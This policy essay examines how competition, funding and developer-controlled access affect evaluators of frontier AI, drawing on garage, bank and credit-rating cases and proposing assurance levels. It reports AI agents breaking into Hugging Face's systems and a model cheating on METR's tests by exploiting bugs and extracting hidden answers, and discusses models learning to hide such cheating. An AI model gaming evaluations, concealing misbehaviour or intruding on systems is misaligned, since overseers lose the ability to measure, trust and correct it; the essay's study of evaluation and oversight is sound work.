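Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages also appeared to use leniency to break into the market. These results closely match the story of Alder and Birch.

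The study compared garages in different places rather than running an experiment, so cars near crowded groups of garages might differ in ways the data don't show. The state also restricted what garages could charge, which left leniency as one of the few ways to attract customers. The effect might be weaker where garages can compete freely on price. But price competition may not help much with frontier AI, because a developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from Heron will care far more about a quick pass than about saving half a million on the test.

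Public bodies can be lenient too, even when the examined company doesn't choose its examiner. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set by law. Both apply the same rules and use the same grading scale. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare them. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines a bank, a difference in grades is unlikely to come from one supervisor getting healthier banks.

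Federal supervisors lowered a bank's grade almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising grades more often. Under federal supervisors, banks reported worse assets and held more capital relative to their risks. Tougher grading isn't necessarily more accurate, but state supervisors' leniency was associated with higher rates of bank failure, which suggests that it did harm.

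Agarwal and colleagues linked the difference to the weight that supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of later jobs at banks. A state supervisor may hesitate to downgrade a bank whose lending keeps local businesses open. A government institute that tests Heron could hesitate for a similar reason if its ministers were counting on the developer for jobs and investment. State supervisors also faced some competition, since a bank can exchange its state charter for a national one.

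### The mortgage ratings of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments, divided into slices. The junior slices absorbed losses first, so the senior slices could earn the top rating, AAA, even if many of the loans were risky. Many of these securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

Rating agencies faced almost every pressure towards leniency. An agency was typically paid only if it issued the rating. Moody's president acknowledged that issuers did a lot of shopping around for ratings and that the market couldn't see which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired. Unlike a company with public accounts, the issuer of a mortgage security could also prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. The agencies also depended heavily on a few clients. In a sample examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission,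 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of deals in subprime mortgage securities, which were based on loans to riskier borrowers. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. An analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

Bolton and colleagues collect several findings that fit this account. Griffin and Tang found that rating agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models, which tended to raise the rating. He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers received more favourable ratings. Ashcraft and colleagues found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

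The rival explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate the severity of what happened. The economist Charles Calomiris pointed out that the subprime market had developed only after the previous US housing downturn, of 1989 to 1991. The agencies therefore had no record of how subprime loans performed when house prices fell.

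One wrong assumption can make a credit rating very inaccurate. Take a pool of two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior slice that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the borrowers always default together, for example because house prices fall, the chance is 10%. In that case, an honest agency that assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, and so would a government agency.

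Model error doesn't explain why adjustments tended to go upwards or why large clients did better, and leniency doesn't explain why the models were too optimistic. The two problems also made each other worse, because honest agencies can disagree more when their models are uncertain, which gives issuers more ratings to choose from. Nobody has established how much of the failure each problem caused. The effect of competition is even harder to isolate, since Fitch already had a substantial share of this market early on and there is no clear change to study as there was with corporate bonds.

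Mortgage issuers also learned to design products to pass the test. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an issuer that gets a bad rating moves just enough risk into the junior slice for the senior slice to reach the top grade. It can do this as easily with one agency as with two. A developer could similarly adjust Heron until it barely passes a known test, without changing its abilities outside the test. Having a single evaluator would not prevent this.

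### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

These theories and cases suggest that competition is most likely to do harm under the following conditions.

| Condition | Where it appeared | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the evaluator | Mortgage securities, car tests | Common now, and typical of current proposals |
| The client can keep a bad result quiet | Mortgage securities | Largely holds unless a contract or law requires disclosure |
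| Honest evaluators often disagree | Mortgage securities | Likely, because the tests are new and noisy, but nobody knows how often |
| Other people bear most of the harm | Car tests | Holds for catastrophic misuse, but much less for everyday reliability |
| Mistakes come to light late or never | Corporate bonds | Holds for rare catastrophes, but less for safeguards that outsiders can attack |
| A few clients supply most of the work | Mortgage securities | There are few developers, but evaluators depend on them to different degrees |

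Whether the first condition holds is partly up to lawmakers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers under the main US proposals for licensed private verification.

Customers may not object to lenient certifiers. Scholl observes that people who buy a building usually want strict fire codes, whereas some buyers of AI might regard a lenient certifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. It is unknown how many buyers think this way, or how many would trust a certificate less if it came from an evaluator known to be lenient.

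There is also no direct evidence yet that competition has made evaluators of frontier AI more lenient. The compulsory audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, and nobody has records for certified models comparable to the default records for bonds. It would help to know how often developers have dropped evaluators after critical reports, but developers and evaluators have little reason to publish this.

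Competition between evaluators is also likely to be safer for certificates about a model's safeguards than for certificates about its dangerous capabilities, because mistakes about safeguards are easier to discover. If Birch certifies that Heron's safeguards hold and a hobbyist gets round them a week later, everyone can see the mistake, and Birch's reputation suffers while it still has clients to lose. If Birch certifies that Heron would give a novice no substantial help with a weapon, the public may never find out whether Birch was right.

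## How independent are the evaluators of frontier models today?

Several of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI take no fees from the developers they examine, so unlike Alder, they have no sales to lose. But they still need things only a developer can provide, such as unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff. Their independence therefore depends on the terms of this access as well as on who pays them.

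### Donors, investors and clients

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

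These two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is money promised, which donors may pay over several years, while the second comes from a tax filing for a single year. If donors pay the $71 million over three years, METR will receive about $24 million a year, or 1.7 times its 2024 contributions. If they pay it all within a year, METR will receive more than five times its 2024 contributions.

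METR says on its website, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for its work on developers' models. It does accept access and free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Apollo Research and Transluce are two other small research organisations. Apollo tests models for deception and sabotage, often before release, and OpenAI includes its findings in the safety documents for new models. Transluce examines how AI systems behave and how well developers' own tests capture that behaviour. Most evaluators of this kind are nonprofits, according to CNBC.

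Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million from investors in August. The consulting firm Accenture has placed staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the work, but it said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

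Evaluators funded by donations can still have ties to the industry. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, had raised $7.5 million when it launched, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He may well be right, but these donors are also paid by the companies that the audits would examine.

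### What the developer decides

A developer usually chooses which evaluators to let in, and it can also control what they see, how long they have and what they publish. Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues for judging whether an evaluation was free enough from these controls. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to ask the model any question, and ideally they should be able to study its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how its results are presented.

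In practice, evaluators often lack full independence. Kalkar and colleagues cite Charnock and colleagues (2026) on developers that limit evaluators' access to model details, and Stosz and colleagues on developers that demand very short turnaround times. In 2025, METR complained publicly that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

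A rushed test is less precise, and it also tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. This happens even if the evaluator is completely honest, because it can report only the abilities it has found. METR, for example, expected that o3 would have scored higher if testers had put more effort into drawing out its abilities.

Companies can also have partial control over what an evaluator publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

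A developer that can remove facts from an evaluator's report has some influence over the conclusions, even if it can't edit them. Suppose an evaluator learns that the developer monitors only 40% of what its model does inside the company. If the developer removes the figure, the evaluator can still write that monitoring is incomplete, but readers won't know whether the gap is 60% or 2%.

### Six days at OpenAI

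In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited METR to investigate what the agents had done. Two METR employees did the work with a third researcher, and the nonprofit Redwood Research also took part. METR said it accepted no payment.

The investigators at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). For three people, that is at most 18 working days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

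This analysis used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the California State Senate's website. That was about 3% of METR's contributions in 2024 and less than 1% of the commitments it announced in August. METR could probably have afforded to pay, and a rule requiring it to would have removed one conflict of interest at modest cost. But paying would not have given METR a right to see the records. Adan and colleagues say credits from a provider give an evaluator only partial control over an evaluation's resources, because the provider can withdraw them. By contrast, they treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period.

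The model that did the analysis also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook the same kinds of misbehaviour, the analysis could have missed some of what the agents did. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have provided a check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its internal records.

METR published a detailed report on August 26 that contained much that was embarrassing for OpenAI, whatever say OpenAI had over the text. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigators were also open about the weaknesses of their methods. The case therefore doesn't suggest that METR went easy on OpenAI. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and OpenAI decided how many days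 METR had on site.

### From pledges to contracts

On September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies, meaning outsiders who work within a developer and have nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised the same day that his company would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

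More companies made this promise on September 29, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to oversee the findings. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. The National Law Review points out that it has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could therefore comply with the Accord by hiring a lenient auditor and showing the report only to its own board.

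Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job" (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. All three suspected that the company was punishing them for their safety work.

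OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside organisations. But AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not say more specifically what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

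The dismissals could discourage cooperation with evaluators whichever account is true. Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account doesn't know exactly which conversations crossed the line, so the safest response is to say less. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such reluctance matters a great deal for embedded evaluators, because a conversation with an engineer can reveal a problem that nobody thought to document.

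Anthropic was the first of the two to announce detailed terms with METR. On October 15 it said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

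This is a much stronger position than most evaluators have, even at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, run narrow tests and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and don't need permission. METR is so far the only evaluator on the top tier. Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but METR is there by Anthropic's agreement, without the legal authority that bank inspectors have.

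OpenAI announced its own agreements on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR did not come true. The terms vary considerably between the four, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Reported limits |
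|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
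| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care, but other reporting supports its main point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so this is of little use to an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly.

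OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the assessors can also see material that outsiders normally can't, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. The November agreements therefore go well beyond ordinary outside testing but don't provide employee-like access.

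Having four evaluators also provides less of a cross-check than it might seem, because they mostly examine different things. METR and Apollo both look at whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model, but if Transluce misses a gap in OpenAI's tests, Goodfire won't necessarily find it.

### Why developers hold things back

Developers have good reasons for some of these limits. A thief who obtained the details of a model's design could save years of research, and each outsider with access gives thieves another account to break into. Evaluators also work with competing companies. METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and each company will want assurance that its plans don't reach the other. Customer data and legal advice need protection whoever the evaluator is. And if an evaluator finds a way around Heron's safeguards, publishing the method before the developer has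 fixed the flaw would help attackers.

Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. These reasons are broad enough that a developer could also use them to hide an embarrassing finding. An evaluator that hasn't seen a document can't easily challenge a claim that it is too sensitive to share.

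Anthropic's terms with METR deal with this better than a general right to withhold, because they limit redactions to narrow categories and let METR object in public. For security flaws, a fixed deadline would similarly limit the developer's power to withhold findings. Giving the developer 30 days to repair Heron would delay publication by a month, rather than the indefinite delay that could follow if it had as long as it needed.

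### What do evaluators compete for?

The theories of leniency in the previous section mostly concern competition for paying clients, which describes only part of today's market. Vals AI must satisfy its investors, and a firm such as Accenture may hope to sell a developer other services, as Andersen did with Enron. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

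Nonprofits also worry about access. A METR employee, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they watch what they say so that developers will invite them back.

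Evaluators may be under more pressure to keep their access to models than to keep their fees. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another among thousands of companies that use AI, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. An evaluator of catastrophic risk that loses access to two or three of those companies' models has little left to study, and its donors may then doubt that it is worth funding. Even without a threat from a developer, an evaluator might soften a sentence or leave a doubtful finding for the next report.

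Evaluators compete for talent mainly with the developers themselves. Barnes has said that METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in economics, philosophy or political science, according to Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Evaluators who want such a job have a reason not to offend a future employer, although Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that this motive made bank supervisors lenient. OpenAI's November protocols cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which could reduce the problem if they are long enough.

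Reputation is the one reward that probably makes evaluators stricter. Donors want to fund organisations that find real problems, and a developer gains more public trust from being tested by a respected critic than by an unknown firm. Donors who fear a catastrophe might reward alarming reports over accurate ones, but for now the desire for a good reputation seems to offset some of the pressure to be lenient.

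METR's record with Anthropic is the best evidence of this. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the assessment led to calls for new regulation.

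At least one evaluator, METR, has criticised a developer, Anthropic, and kept its access. But METR has its own funding and is well known, and Anthropic would attract unwelcome attention if it ended that access. A ten-person evaluator that depends on one developer for access has much less protection, and the public would be unlikely to notice if that developer never invited it back.

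## Which functions need common standards or public control?

A legal right of access, which only government can grant, would give a small evaluator much more protection if a developer stopped inviting it back. But government can guarantee access without designing or running the tests. Each of the eight jobs in testing and certification raises different problems, so anyone who wants public control has to argue for it separately in each case.

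### How to assign a job

A certifier that wrongly refuses to approve Heron can correct the mistake the next month, and the delay mainly hurts the developer and its customers. A wrong approval can permanently harm people who never dealt with either company. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to consider how severe and reversible the harm could be when they decide which AI systems need independent evaluation. The same criteria help to decide which jobs need a public authority, because a later fine is a poor substitute for preventive control when the harm is permanent and falls on outsiders.

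Reputation can discipline an evaluator only if others find out about its mistakes. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the July hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. If the companies had stayed silent, a certifier that had approved their internal controls could have kept its reputation. Where poor work can stay hidden, somebody needs the power to recheck it.

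Anyone who compares two models, or holds both to the same limit, needs comparable results, which favours common methods. But if a common method is immature, every evaluator who uses it will share its faults. Much of the difficulty in assigning these functions arises because people need comparable results for frontier AI before there are mature methods for testing it.

Secret information limits how many evaluators can compete. A test of Heron's knowledge of pathogens might draw on classified research, but government can clear a few private evaluators to see it, so secrecy doesn't always require a public tester. Company secrets also affect what the public can learn. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public report. METR said this review did not change its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the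 legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could remove a company's right to block such conclusions without moving the test into a government laboratory.

The case for public control is clearest for functions that involve coercion. A private evaluator can refuse Heron a certificate and publish its reasons, but it can't fine the developer, seize its records or order it to withdraw the model unless a law gives the evaluator that power.

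| Job | Criteria that weigh most | What should be common | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what risk is acceptable | Outsiders bear the harm, which may be permanent, and the decision binds everyone | The limit itself | A legislature, or a regulator under a statute |
| Write the standard | Results must be comparable, but methods are immature | Definitions and reporting now, test methods later | Experts can write it, but a public authority must adopt it before it binds anyone |
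| Invent test methods | Methods are immature, and a failed idea does little harm if nobody relies on it | Very little | No single body |
| Run the tests | Poor work is hard to detect, and some tests need secret information | Records of what the testers did | Evaluators for most tests, and a public institute or cleared evaluators for classified ones |
| Judge the evidence | A wrong pass can harm outsiders permanently | The burden of proof | Evaluators can give an opinion, but a regulator should decide if the law makes release depend on it |
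| Issue a certificate | Readers must be able to compare certificates and can't easily spot bad ones | Wording, scope and expiry | Evaluators, if a public authority can suspend them |
| Accredit the evaluators | A lax accreditor weakens every certificate, and few people would notice | The entry requirements | One body with public backing |
| Enforce | Coercion | The penalties and the right to appeal | A regulator or a court |

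The law can change which criteria apply. While certification is voluntary, a firm that judges Heron's results gives an expert opinion. Once the law forbids the release of an uncertified model, the same judgement can put the developer out of business, and the developer can reasonably expect a public authority to be accountable for it.

### Private standards and public experiments

Common standards can exist without public control. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* (Hadfield and Freedman) gives American railways as one example. They used a private body, the General Time Convention, to agree on time zones, track gauges and signalling. The Internet Engineering Task Force similarly coordinates the internet's technical requirements.

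Railway companies had a strong commercial reason to agree on a standard, since without one their trains couldn't run on each other's track. AI developers gain much less from comparable safety results, and a developer that expects to compare badly has a reason to resist them. Private agreement on a standard is therefore likely to be harder to reach for frontier AI.

A private standard also binds only those who accept it. Hadfield and Freedman note that the fire codes of the NFPA, a private body, are binding because state fire marshals adopt them into law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private membership organisation, regulates thousands of US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In both cases, private experts do much of the work and government makes compliance compulsory.

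Public control doesn't require uniform methods either. A regulator could require every developer to have its model tested for whether it can help with biological weapons, while leaving scientists plenty of choice about how to test it. For example, the regulator could pay for three different kinds of test and drop those that predict novices' success poorly.

### One model with three time horizons

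METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why some functions need common standards. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time people need to do the task. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for ten hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

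Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

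An evaluator has to decide how to count attempts in which a model cheats. Suppose Heron tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, Heron succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is probably below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is probably above 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, Heron succeeds on three of the remaining six, which puts its horizon at about 20 hours.

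For Sol, the choice had a much larger effect.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with an estimated horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard rule but not under either of the others. A developer that could choose its evaluator would have reason to pick one that used the standard rule.

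Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know what the model can do within the rules. A regulator might care more that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, which a score of zero would not show. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five working years.

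A common counting rule would make results easier to compare, but not necessarily accurate. METR considers none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators using the same counting rule could still get different results.

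METR's report defined cheating, identified its standard rule and gave the result under alternative rules. All evaluators could adopt these practices in common while still inventing their own tasks.

### China's question banks

China has standardised much more than reporting. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed types of risk. An appendix describes three banks of test questions.

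| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal figures come from the website Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the current standard. The 5% ceiling was already in the February 2024 requirements, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

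The appendix is labelled "for reference", but developers have a strong reason to follow it. A model must be filed with China's internet regulator before the public can legally use it, according to China Media Project, and the standard is meant to support that process.

Some of the design is sensible. A developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything, because the third question bank tests for excessive refusals. The testers must also update the questions at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed list.

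But the standard makes results look more comparable than they are. It sets the size of each question bank and the subjects it must cover, but not how hard the questions must be. Two models could each refuse 95% of the questions even if one was given blunt requests and the other cleverly disguised ones.

The 90% rule also gives every unacceptable answer the same weight. A model can give 100 such answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass that test, whether they are insults about people's home regions or something much worse. The rule would be useless as a limit on Heron's help with weapons, because an attacker may need only one helpful answer.

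None of the standard's 31 risks explicitly covers loss of human control over a model, or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a frontier developer could meet every target and learn little about those dangers. The omission doesn't prove that Chinese regulators ignore them, because the Standardization Administration of China aimed the standard mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

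Fixed targets also encourage people to prepare for the test. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes specialised agencies that help AI companies pass. Some of this preparation may make models better at following the rules, but it may also teach them to recognise the kind of question the test uses.

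For frontier AI, that second possibility is a serious problem. METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If a regulator limited cheating to 5% of attempts, developers would train their models to stay below the limit. The regulator might then be unable to tell whether a model had stopped cheating or learned to hide it.

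Nor does a government standard guarantee independence from developers. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted China's.

### Common grades with open methods

A regulator can avoid many of these drawbacks by standardising how evaluators describe their work and letting them choose how to do it. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard process and a standard report structure covering the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. Auditors would choose their own methods and measures, and could change the scope if they found something unexpected.

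Kalkar and colleagues would standardise more. They want a standards body to set minimum requirements, including approved test methods, reporting templates and acceptable ways of treating uncertainty. But the body would add requirements only as methods mature, and evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. This seems a reasonable way to move from open methods to common ones, if the body also removes methods that stop working.

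Assurance grades are especially useful when methods differ, because readers can use them to see how much an evaluator accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
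| 2: moderate | Months, with deeper access to models, some logs, incident records and staff | Carelessness, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception and tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
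| 4: very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an evaluator might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that Heron can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It would rely largely on the developer's statements for anything it couldn't test. METR's evaluation of Sol seems closest to this level. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

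At level 2, the evaluator repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the version it examined is the one customers use. It also interviews staff to find out whether they follow the written policies. These checks could reveal that the developer ran five trials of Heron and reported only the best, but they might not reveal a secret sixth trial on another model.

A level 3 evaluator watches major training runs and releases as they happen. It could check how the developer used its computing power and so rule out a hidden training run above an agreed size. It would still have to assume that its monitoring equipment worked as intended.

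Level 4 is for people who expect the developer to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues give the example of checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the evidence, and some would attack the verification system to look for weaknesses.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level 1 was already achievable and that level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Nobody could therefore provide level 4 if a law required it now.

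The grade describes how closely auditors examined Heron and doesn't directly measure how safe it is. Auditors in a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that Heron's safeguards are terrible. Closer access also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

Higher levels of assurance also need more public control. One small organisation can do level 1 work. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues think that level 4 will probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Private evaluators can therefore run tests on their own at level 1 but may be unable to do so at higher levels.

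### Which jobs belong outside the evaluator?

Hadfield and Freedman argue that only government can make the value choices behind AI rules, set baselines that bind everyone, decide who is legally responsible for harm, and license the private evaluators. They want competing evaluators to design and run the tests. The liability rules support the market for evaluation, because insurers can't price AI risks without knowing who will have to pay. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, so he isn't neutral.

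Kalkar and colleagues agree that lawmakers should decide which risks require evaluation, but they give evaluators a smaller role. In their view, no one should both set and apply a rule, or police their own application of one. Separate bodies would write the standards, validate the test methods, and approve and review the evaluators. Regulators and courts would decide the consequences.

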